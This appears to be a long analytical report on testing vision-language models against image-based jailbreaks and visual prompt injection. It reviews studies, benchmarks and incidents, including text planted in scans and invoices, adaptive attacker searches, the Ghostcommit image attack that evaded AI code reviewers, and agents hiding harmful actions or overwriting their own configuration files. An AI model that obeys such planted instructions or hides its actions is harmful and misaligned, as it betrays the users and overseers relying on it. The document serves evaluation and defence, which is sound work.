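The main-text figures and the averages cannot both be right, because the four rates for typed prompts would average at most 26%, not 35%. The appendix is much more credible than the main text because it agrees closely with the original paper, which also prints the underlying ratings. For GPT-4o, 498 of 5,926 ratings of answers to picture prompts reported some harm (8.4%), compared with 1,783 of 5,926 for typed prompts (30.1%). The appendix also contradicts the later paper's claim that typed prompts were more effective against every first-round model, because Qwen VL Plus clearly gave harmful answers more often to picture prompts.

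Ford and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of individual ratings above "not at all harmful". By the second measure, an answer that four of 16 raters find mildly harmful counts as a quarter of a success.

GPT-4o accounts for the whole advantage of typed text. The other three models average 38% with pictures and 37% without. GPT-4o seems to have been unusually likely to refuse picture prompts. The team's statistical model puts its chance of a flat refusal at 83% for picture prompts and 40% for typed ones. Some pairs were also imperfect matches. In one, the typed version names a singer and asks for her home address, while the picture version shows a photograph of her. A model that does not identify people from photographs would fail to help with the picture version, whatever its policy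 on home addresses.

The gap was small for three of the four models in the second round. GPT-5's rate was 27.4% with a picture and 26.2% without, a difference of about four of the 363 prompts, which is too small to interpret without a paired statistical test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was about 19% or 20% in both cases, and Qwen Omni's was 35.4% with a picture and 33.5% without. Pixtral Large was weaker against typed text, with a rate of 60%, compared with 50% for pictures.

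### Did the newer models get worse?

By these figures, the rate for picture prompts tripled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, from 9% to 27%. Most of the new harm was mild, though the published severity counts combine picture and typed prompts. The share of ratings at "mildly harmful", defined on the scale as minor and negligible, rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while the share at "moderately harmful" or above fell from 15.2% to 12.7%. "Extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Whether a tester concludes that GPT-5 is safer or less safe than GPT-4o therefore depends on whether they count mild harm.

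Claude's share of harmful ratings rose under both rules. Ratings of moderate harm or worse went from 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 8.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two rounds had different numbers of raters, and a slightly stricter group could move many answers from harmless to mildly harmful. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

Refusal rates changed even more than harm rates did. Flat refusals made up 63% of ratings for GPT-4o but only 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still received "not at all harmful" in 73% of ratings, so it usually answered harmlessly instead of declining. It would have looked almost defenceless in a test that counted only refusals. The team attributes the Claude models' low harm rates to frequent refusals, but its own counts do not support this. Flat refusals made up 13% of ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and under 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

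The study also provides less evidence about pictures than its size suggests. In 211 of the 363 picture prompts, the harmful words were typed next to a harmless picture, so a text filter could have caught them. Only 89 prompts had harmful text inside the picture, and another 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless or ambiguous words. The overall comparison therefore mostly measures whether adding a picture changes the response to a typed request. Estimated success rates for the three methods ranged from 18% for text in the picture to 26% for harmful typed text, with overlapping margins of error.

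### Requests written in the picture

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, isolated the written request. They took harmful prompts on seven subjects, such as deception, violence and substance abuse, from an existing English collection and machine-translated them into six other languages. They then turned each prompt into an image of black text on one line against a white background.

The researchers tested three models that are now out of date: GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL. They gave each model every prompt as typed text and as a picture, both with and without a jailbreak text in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer normally writes). They repeated the test with three samples of 140 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful.

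Without the jailbreak text, the picture succeeded more often than typed text in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and language. The share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, averaged over the three models, was:

| Language | Typed | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 4% |
| Spanish | 1% | 5% |
| French | 2% | 8% |
| German | 4% | 10% |
| Valencian | 3% | 18% |
| Czech | 2% | 19% |
| Slovenian | 5% | 24% |

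In English there was almost no difference on average, and Llama 4 Scout was safer with pictures (4%) than with typed text (11%). Appen's prompts were all in English, so its small overall gap is consistent with these results.

Harmful requests succeeded much more often when they combined a picture with a less widely used language. Requests typed in Slovenian succeeded about as rarely as those typed in English, and so did English requests in pictures. Slovenian requests in pictures succeeded 24% of the time, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the effects of language and format were merely additive. The largest increase was for Valencian on GPT-4.1 mini, from 1% for typed requests to 32% for pictures.

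A developer could therefore test typed prompts in many languages and picture prompts in English, get good results on both, and miss the weakness. Anthropic, for example, does not describe a picture version of its seven-language test.

Poor translation cannot easily explain the gap, since the typed and image versions used the same sentences. A missing instruction might explain part of it. Derner and Batistič sent the images with no typed text, so the model had to work out what the user wanted and might have treated a question as text to discuss or complete. Testers could check this by adding the same neutral typed line, such as "Answer the question in the image," to half the trials. The test set also needs other scripts, because all seven languages use the Latin alphabet.

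The jailbreak text did not reliably help the attacker. On GPT-4.1 mini, adding it to pictures lowered their success rate in six of the seven languages and made no difference in the seventh. It also requires control of the system prompt, which a developer building on the model has but an ordinary user of the invoice assistant does not. For testing a finished assistant, a picture without the jailbreak text is a simpler and more realistic attack.

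Derner and Batistič suggest extracting and filtering the text in each picture, but the recognition software and the filter must both work in the language of that text. If either is weak in Slovenian, the attack may still succeed in the language where it worked best.

### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Text extraction does not help with the manager's signature, because there is no forbidden sentence to extract. The harm depends on whose signature it is and what the worker wants done with it:

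| Uploaded picture | "Put this on the approval form" | "Is this legible?" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's own signature | Harmless | Harmless |
| Manager's signature, without permission | Forgery | Harmless |

Suppose a system checks pictures with one filter and typed text with another, and blocks a message if either filter flags it. The picture filter must allow an image of a manager's signature, because a user may only be asking whether it is legible. The text filter must allow a request to put a signature on a form, because workers may be signing their own forms. A message that combines the two to forge the manager's signature will then pass both filters. Making either filter more accurate would not help, because the picture and the text are each acceptable alone, so the system needs a check that evaluates them together.

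The table also works as a test design. Testers should submit all four combinations and count a pass only when the system stops the forgery and helps with the other three. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses everything involving a signature would score perfectly.

The test must also give the model enough information to identify the harm. If the worker uploads an unlabelled signature, nothing shows that it belongs to someone else, and helping is a reasonable mistake. Testers could put the manager's name on the form and have the worker mention earlier in the conversation that the manager has not approved it. They should also try sending the signature and the request in separate messages, because a filter that checks only the latest message would miss the connection, while the model can still access the earlier picture.

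Measured results for combined requests are scarce. Appen's scheme had no category for them, because each of its three methods placed the harm in either the words or the picture. Zhang and colleagues' comparison included an attack, developed by Cui and colleagues, that builds on safe images over several messages. It succeeded on 1.6% of test items on GPT-5, 15.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39.1% on the open model InternVL3-8B. These items were image-dependent requests about technical material, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday cases like the signature.

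### Pictures that words cannot replace

Zhang and colleagues built their VE-Safety benchmark around requests that depend on an image, which they call cases of visual exclusivity. A request qualifies if a text-only model fails at it, even when given a description of the image, and a model given the image itself can succeed, over several messages if necessary.

The definition gives no numerical cut-off for failure or success, so two teams could disagree about borderline items. A labelled picture can still qualify if the answer depends on how the parts connect, because a list of part names would not be enough to assemble them.

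The condition about descriptions means only that a description cannot supply the harmful answer. It might still reveal that the request is dangerous. A filter can recognise "a drawing of a weapon" next to a question about assembly without knowing the position of every component. Zhang and colleagues argue that screening by caption misses the structural details that make the harm possible. This is true, but those details matter less for blocking a request than for answering it. Captions are more likely to fail with pictures that look ordinary, such as a floor plan, where the harm depends on what the user intends to do in the building.

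The 440 items include circuit diagrams, floor plans, chemical formulas and medical images. The researchers kept 320 for the final test and first asked each question without disguising it. An answer counted as a success only if it served the harmful goal and gave specific, usable information from the picture. They also tried FigStep, an older method that turns the request itself into a picture of text.

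| Model | Direct request | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 13.4% | 23.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.2% | 44.4% |

These figures are shares of test items. The direct request succeeded on two of 320 items on GPT-5 and 27 of 320 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. FigStep succeeded more often than the direct request on every model except GPT-5, so a model that usually refuses a typed question about a diagram may still answer when the question is also a picture. The study's automated attacker, which spreads a request over several messages, had even higher success rates: 13.8% on GPT-5, 46.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.4% to 65.0% on the three open models.

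Newer models have replaced these, and low direct rates would be weak reassurance anyway, because a model can fail to give a harmful answer either by refusing or by misreading the drawing. Both count as safe under the success rule, since vague or incorrect instructions would not be usable. If the cause is misreading, the model will become more dangerous as its vision improves, even if it is no more willing to help. Claude's direct rate rose between versions 3.7 and 4.5, but these results cannot show whether the newer model read the drawings better or refused less often.

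Pairing each item with a harmless equivalent would help to separate the two explanations. Alongside the weapon drawing, testers could submit a diagram of flat-pack furniture with a similar number of parts and ask the same question. If the model explains the furniture correctly and declines to explain the weapon, it is probably refusing because it recognized the harm. If it gets both wrong, the test has only measured how well it reads diagrams.

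Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers and compared its grades with those of nine human annotators on 400 conversations. It agreed with the human consensus 88.5% of the time on whether an answer contained usable harmful information. Claude graded its own answers in part of the study, which could have biased the results, but other companies' models gave the same verdict in more than 97% of cases. An error rate of around one in ten is tolerable when comparing 8% with 46%, but it is a bigger problem for a rate as low as GPT-5's 0.6%, where people should check every apparent success by hand.

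### Editing photographs of real people

Combined requests are especially damaging in image editors. An ordinary portrait is harmless, and so are most requests to change someone's clothes. But the same tools can turn a photograph of a colleague or classmate into a sexual image without that person's consent. The harm happens as soon as the system produces the picture, whereas dangerous instructions cause harm only when someone follows them.

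The European Union banned AI "nudifier" apps in 2026. The ban followed worldwide outrage over nude images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had made of people without their consent, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It applies to systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

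The EU ban on AI nudification covers edits of uploaded photographs because its text includes the word "manipulates", and it applies to more than apps made for nudification. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against the banned material, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection. The provisional agreement in May called these measures "reasonable", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Neither "adequate" nor "reasonable" specifies how well the safeguards must work, but a provider that has never tested edits of real photographs would find it hard to argue that its safeguards meet either standard.

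Services that exist to make these images are a job for enforcement, and testing will do little about them. The day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. Tests are useful for general-purpose editors, whose developers want to prevent this use and need to know how often they fail to do so.

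OpenAI publishes results for its image generator. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, the company describes checks on the typed request, on any uploaded picture and on the finished image. It ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and the model made one in 685 cases. The check on images would have caught 598 of these and the check on prompts another 60, which left 27. A second mode, which reasons before it draws, made forbidden images less often, but the checks missed a larger share of them:

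| Mode | Forbidden images made, as a share of all attempts | Share of those that the checks missed | Forbidden images missed, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Thinking | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.8% |

The overall results are almost equal, but the risks differ because in thinking mode the user depends more on the model's own caution. If an attack overcame that caution, it would face checks that let through one forbidden image in eight.

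OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the next generation and describes a new safeguard that suits the problem well, in which the system analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to look for malicious edits. On a new set of prompts, the larger 2.5 model showed the user a forbidden image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which would be consistent with a drop from four failures to one on about 193 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in any category.

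The card gives no separate result for edits of uploaded photographs. It groups image-based requests and compromising depictions of real people with religious figures, religious satire and jailbreak attempts in a category called "Other". The larger model showed a forbidden image in 1.64% of the tests in that category. A reader cannot tell whether the failures involved photographs of real people, or how well the new joint check works.

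A dedicated test would use photographs of adult volunteers. Testers would submit each photograph with a request for a harmless edit, such as a new background, then with a request for a forbidden edit, and then with the same forbidden request plus a claim that the person pictured consents. The editor cannot verify that claim from the image. Refusing every intimate edit of a real person would block some lawful requests, but it is the only rule that does not depend on the user telling the truth.

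Testers can avoid making intimate images of the volunteers by recording whether the system stops the request before the generator runs. This method does not test the check on finished images, which caught far more in OpenAI's standard-mode test than the prompt check added. Testers would have to test the image check separately, using lawful pictures of adults who have agreed to this use.

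## Instructions planted in images that assistants and agents read

An office worker who uploads an image of a supplier's invoice may not notice that it also contains a line addressed to the assistant. Researchers call this attack visual prompt injection. It differs from a user photographing a forbidden request, because that user knows what is in the picture. The damage depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only answers questions can mislead the worker, while one with a payment function can send the money to someone else.

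The idea dates from the first chatbots that accepted pictures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues as one of two that formalised the difference between direct and indirect prompt injection. It also cites two 2023 papers that extended the attack to images. Fu and colleagues studied pictures that make a model misuse its tools, and Bailey and colleagues studied what they called image hijacks. Both teams used computed pixel changes. According to Chen and colleagues, image hijacks could force a chosen output from a model whose weights the attacker had, but did not work on commercial models. Most later tests of commercial systems have used ordinary readable words, which an attacker can put in an image without having the model's weights.

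### Text on medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether a few planted words could make a model overlook cancer. They used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed malignant tumours, three of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of skin cancers, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked the model in a typed prompt to describe the image and fill in a template, and planted an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

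The researchers put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the picture itself, or in another picture that came just before it. They also varied the size and contrast of the words in the pictures, and ran every combination three times. The models had often missed tumours even in clean pictures, so the useful measure is how much the miss rate rose:

| Model | Tumours missed, clean input | Tumours missed, planted instruction | Share of otherwise detected tumours that the attack hid |
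|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is the rise in the miss rate divided by the share of tumours the model found in clean pictures. For GPT-4o, that is (89 − 22)/(100 − 22). Clusmann and colleagues instead report the rise itself as the attack success rate, which makes Reka Core (51%) look less vulnerable than GPT-4o (67%) because Reka Core had fewer correct answers to lose.

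Making the words faint or tiny hardly weakened the attack on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened it much more on the two Claude models, cutting the miss rate from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus. That 14% is lower than Claude 3 Opus's miss rate on clean pictures, which shows how noisy results from 18 patients can be.

Two simple defences mostly failed: a prompt that demanded ethical behaviour, and a second copy of the model that checked the first answer for signs of tampering. The ethical prompt did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

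All these models are long out of date, and the test was easy for the attacker because the user asked only for a description, a request that a false description still satisfies. The pooled results also include instructions typed as text, so they do not measure images alone. Still, the study showed that a model could read a scan correctly and then give a dangerous answer because of a few words in the corner. A doctor who looked at the same scan could still catch the error.

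### How a planted line competes with the user's request

When the worker asks for the total on an invoice, the model also processes every other line on the page. If one of those lines is a planted instruction, the model can treat it as part of the document, which is usually right, or act on it. A planted instruction to drop the worker's question and do something else succeeds only if the model follows it instead of answering the question.

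Chen and colleagues found a way to plant instructions that don't compete with the user's request. The planted text specifies how the answer should start, so the model can comply and then go on to answer the user. An invoice assistant attacked this way might pay the attacker and then correctly report the invoice total. The attack that produced false cancer reports exploited a similar weakness, since the model could describe the organ as requested while calling it healthy.

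The two cases suggest that testers should give special attention to attacks that stay close to the user's task. For an assistant that pays invoices, paying a different account is about as close as an attack can get. Dziemian and colleagues also chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing, but they left it to later work to vary how closely the two are related, so their data don't measure how much closeness helps an attacker.

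### Four requirements for a realistic test

Chen and colleagues set four conditions for a test of visual prompt injection. The user must make a specific request, such as asking for a field on a form. The attacker may change only the image. The attack must produce a specific harmful result chosen in advance, so a vague or less accurate answer does not count. The attack must also work on commercial models through their ordinary interface, without access to the weights.

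Chen and colleagues judged that each earlier attack fell short on at least one condition. Image hijacks needed access to the model's weights. An attack with fake pop-up windows worked on commercial models, but it could only steer an agent towards a particular button. Three other methods met all four conditions according to the papers that introduced them, but Chen and colleagues could not reproduce reliable success on newer models with harder goals. The comparison favours their own method because they chose the conditions themselves. The conditions still make sense for the invoice assistant, whose users always want something specific.

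The team built three scenarios with 100 tasks each. Two of them use the first 100 different images from a public set of questions about scanned documents. In the private-data scenario, the system prompt contains personal details and tells the model not to reveal them, and the attack succeeds if a chosen detail appears in the answer. In the tool-call scenario, the model has a tool that it should use only if the user's request requires it. The attack succeeds only if the model calls that tool with exactly the attacker's arguments, in the format that software would execute, and fails if the model merely announces the call.

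### Fixed instructions and an adaptive attacker

The same models look safe or unsafe in the tool-call scenario depending on how hard the attacker tries. The table gives the share of the 100 tasks in which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language instruction | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| New wording, no search | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| Wordings reused from earlier successes | 6% | 6% | 75% |
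| Adaptive search | 47% | 47% | 85% |

The plain-language instructions follow an earlier benchmark and describe the attacker's goal. The adaptive attacker is another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which writes 32 versions of the planted line at a time. Software adds each version to the image and sends it to the target, and a judge model scores the responses from 1 to 10. The attacker then revises the best version, for up to 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries, per task.

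Better wording accounted for most of the attack's success on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where the attack became a serious threat only with the search. A successful search took a median of 17 rounds (up to 544 queries) on Claude Opus 4.7 and 12 rounds (up to 384 queries) on GPT-5.5. A company that tested either model with a few dozen doctored invoices could easily have concluded that the attack did not work.

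Private details were easier to extract. The plain-language instructions never succeeded on the three commercial models, but the adaptive attacker got the chosen detail in 90% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on the other two. This is probably because a leak doesn't require exact wording, whereas one wrong character can ruin a tool call. Once the model has started a sentence that reveals something, it tends to finish it.

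A supplier could rarely send hundreds of test invoices to the company's own assistant, so Chen and colleagues tried finished attacks in situations the attacker had not prepared for. When they moved the planted line to a different document with a different question, it still succeeded in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at rates of 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker could therefore develop the attack elsewhere, then send a single invoice with a fair chance of success.

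The position and contrast of the text also mattered. Moving the line from the best to the worst of four positions cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 1% on Claude Opus 4.7, from 47% to 0% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 36% on Gemini. When the text had almost no contrast, the attack never worked on Claude or GPT-5.5 but still worked 77% of the time on Gemini. Attacking Claude or GPT-5.5 therefore required text that an attentive worker could have seen. This offers some protection when workers upload invoices, but none when an agent opens images unsupervised.

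All three commercial models now have successors, which may resist these attacks better. The other main limit is that Chen and colleagues put the image in the user's turn, next to the typed question. They expect the attack to work less well when a tool returns the image, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user. This limit hardly affects the invoice assistant, whose users upload the picture themselves, but it matters for an agent that takes its own screenshots.

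### Defences tested after the fact

Chen and colleagues also took their finished attack images and tried them on the same models with simple defences added:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Standing instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Halving the image's resolution, then enlarging it again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
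| Extracting the text separately and labelling it as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Of the three defences, the one that worked best for GPT-5.5 worked worst for the other models. A company that chose its defence based on another model's results could end up with very little protection.

Having a model find and delete planted instructions from the extracted text worked less well than labelling all of the text as untrusted. Attacks still succeeded 38%, 19% and 46% of the time on the three models, in the order of the table. One possible reason is that the target model still received the original image, which contained the planted line.

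These figures overstate the protection, because the attacker developed every image against an undefended model and had no chance to adapt to the defence. Adaptation had already raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 6% to 47%, so a fair test would run the search again with each defence switched on.

### From a wrong answer to a lasting change

The third scenario imitates OpenClaw, the agent that the same team later attacked in a real chat channel. The simulated agent has a tool for writing files and a system prompt that includes a warning not to obey outside content. The attacker is a stranger in the channel who can send text and a picture. The attack succeeds only if the agent overwrites one of its own configuration files with a line that permits something forbidden, and does so without saying anything else, so that nobody in the channel notices.

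With text alone, even after an adaptive search, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of tasks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With text and an image together, it worked in 90% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The difference is large, but the experiment didn't test an image alone, so it can't show whether the image would have been enough or whether the attack needs both image and text. The attacker also improved the text in one condition and the image in the other, where the accompanying text stayed fixed. A third condition with the same fixed text and a blank image would have separated the effect of the image from that of the text. The result still contradicts the common assumption that a system which resists determined text attacks will resist the same attacker using images.

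The attack is more serious for agents because it targets their configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt each time it starts, so a line from a stranger's untrusted content would become part of the agent's most trusted instructions at the next launch and stay there until someone removed it. A worker who receives one wrong answer can check it against the page, but a change to an agent's own rules puts every later task at risk, including tasks without images.

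### Screens in a public competition

Many more people have tried to attack screen-reading agents. Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The average success rate per attempt was 4.82% for tool-using agents, 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents.

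In the computer-use scenarios, the agent worked through screenshots of simple web pages, such as a booking system or a moderation dashboard. Participants could choose only the words that filled a fixed slot on the page, for example in a sidebar or an advertisement. The contest therefore tested written instructions that a model reads from a screen, and covered little of what an attacker who controls a whole picture could do.

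The average attack success rate is lower for screens than for tool results, but the two averages cover different sets of models. Three models could not accept images, so they were left out of the computer-use scenarios. At least one of them, Kimi K2, was easier to attack than average, with a success rate of 4.8% against about 3.2% overall. Leaving out models that are easier to attack lowers the average for screens.

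Results for individual models vary more. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts through the screen and 8.9% through tools. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, also did worse on screens, failing in 1.1% of attempts compared with 0.6% through tools. The paper describes tool use as the weakest setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but its own figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also weaker on screens.

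In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts across all settings, and its reply met the concealment requirement in about 53% of those cases, giving an overall success rate of 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company worried about payments, because a payment to the wrong account is a loss even if the assistant discloses it. Disclosure does, however, give the worker a chance to call the bank.

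Other features of the contest made attacks easier than they would usually be in practice. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off filters around the models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. But participants had to succeed with a single message and could not build up an attack over several steps. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as measures of real-world security.

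The most effective tactics differed between settings, and only one ranked near the top in more than one setting. A list of attacks collected from coding agents would therefore be a poor test of screens. Results also depend on which model the attacks were collected from. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks collected from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

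Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on complete agent products, which should be closer to the conditions a customer's agent faces.

### What the Fable 5.1 results add

Anthropic reports much lower attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1 on the benchmark that Gray Swan built from these contests. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The rate across all settings was 1.0%, compared with 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their dedicated injection filters, so the product may do better.

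This is strong evidence that newer models resist known attacks far better than those in the first contest, but weaker evidence about how they would hold up against a determined attacker. The benchmark replays attacks developed against other models, and Anthropic reports only on models that the contestants had not targeted. The 4.1% for screens is about what Chen and colleagues got from the new wording without a search (4% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5). Their search then raised both rates to 47%. The tasks differ too much to predict the same increase here, but a rate that is low after a few tries can clearly rise after hundreds.

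The gap between 4.1% and 0.3% does not isolate the extra risk of images over text, because the computer-use and coding scenarios differ in almost everything else: the user's task, the harmful action, the tools, the attackers' tactics and the amount of similar material in the model's training. A proper comparison would give one agent the same page with the same planted words twice, once as a screenshot and once as extracted text, and change nothing else.

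The gap is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs across all three settings. Anthropic counts four in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and one in the 1,653 runs that its classifiers passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8. One or two more successes in coding would have changed the gap considerably.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 further complicates the comparison. The older model answered about half of the coding runs but under 10% of the computer-use runs, so the computer-use result mostly measures Fable 5.1, while the coding result measures a mixture of the two models. Ordinary customers get that mixture. A customer with access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1 would probably get fewer fallbacks and could see a different rate.

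Anthropic concludes that the fallback does not weaken protection, because the success rates were almost equal, at 0.07% for Fable 5.1 and 0.06% for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 answered mainly coding scenarios, where attacks rarely worked on any model, while Fable 5.1 answered nearly all the screen scenarios, where most of the successes occurred. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same scenarios.

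### A picture that got past the reviewers

Images can also carry an instruction past a safeguard that works well on text. In the Ghostcommit demonstration of July 2026, the attack had to get past an AI code reviewer to reach a coding agent. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names the researchers as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City.

The researchers first proposed a change to a software project that openly told agents to leak the project's secrets file, which typically holds passwords and access keys. Two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught this version immediately and rated it severe, according to the Cyber Security News report *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. The researchers then put the harmful instruction in an image and referred the agent to it from a harmless-looking text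 file of project conventions. Malwarebytes adds that the agent followed the instruction during a later task, so a developer who had never seen the proposed change could trigger the leak.

These accounts show that the attack is possible but give no success rate. They also don't show how much the image contributed, because the researchers both moved the instruction into an image and split it between two files. A reviewer might have missed a split instruction even if both halves had been text. Testers could check this by running the same two-part attack with a text file in place of the image.

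The demonstration still shows why the invoice company has to screen every file that the assistant may later open, including files that another document only mentions. If the company screens incoming email for planted instructions but passes attachments straight to the assistant, a supplier has an obvious reason to put the instruction in an attachment.

### Attacks outside research

*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case that the security company Forever Security reported on 22 October. The company found a text file in a customer's downloads folder containing instructions for AI coding agents to install a known malicious software package. It says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not work out how the file had got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

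Researchers carried out the medical, OpenClaw and Ghostcommit attacks, so these show what an attacker could do with an image but not how often anyone tries. An attacker who can succeed with a text file has little reason to use an image. That could change as text filters improve, since the Ghostcommit researchers turned to an image only after reviewers had caught their text.

None of these tests used text that had been printed and photographed. Clusmann and colleagues and Chen and colleagues added their text to image files digitally, and Gray Swan's participants wrote theirs into web pages. A printed sign aimed at a robot or a vehicle would have to stay legible to the model despite distance, angle, glare and motion, so none of these success rates applies to it. A photographed invoice is an easier case, because the worker holds the camera close and wants the small print to be legible. Testers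 can measure the difference cheaply by printing doctored invoices that work as digital files, photographing them with an ordinary phone and submitting both versions.

Companies may also fail to recognise an image attack. Without a saved copy of the picture, they cannot tell whether a payment was caused by a planted instruction, a misread digit or a forged invoice.

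## How to measure weakness to image attacks

A tester can choose what goes into the picture and change one thing at a time to find the cause of a failure, whereas a company investigating a wrong payment has to guess. Testers lose that advantage if they compare unlike attacks, count successes in a misleading way or rely on a faulty grader.

### The same goal in four forms

The basic design takes one goal, such as making the invoice assistant pay a second account, and submits it in four forms:

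| Form | What the model receives | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The attack as text | The baseline |
| Image | The same words in a picture, with a neutral typed line | The effect of moving the words into a picture |
| Both | The words as text and in a picture | Whether the two succeed together where each fails alone |
| Control | The attack as text, with a harmless picture | The effect of attaching any picture at all |

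In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show why testers need a blank-image control. They attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The white image clearly changed the model's willingness to refuse in 17 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. A tester who used an attack image without the control would have attributed to the attack an effect that a blank image also has.

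An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect as the blank image, while filler text of the same length mostly did not. The study covered no hosted commercial models, which may behave differently. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to GPT-4o, now an old model. The plain requests succeeded 1.3% of the time. Adding a harmless picture cut this to 0.0%, while adding an attack picture made of many tiles raised it to 28.4%, so the picture's content clearly mattered in this case.

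That result compares an elaborate picture with a plain request, so it does not show that images are a weaker point than text. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, hiding requests in a code of visual symbols and in an equivalent text code. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual code succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text code 10.7%.

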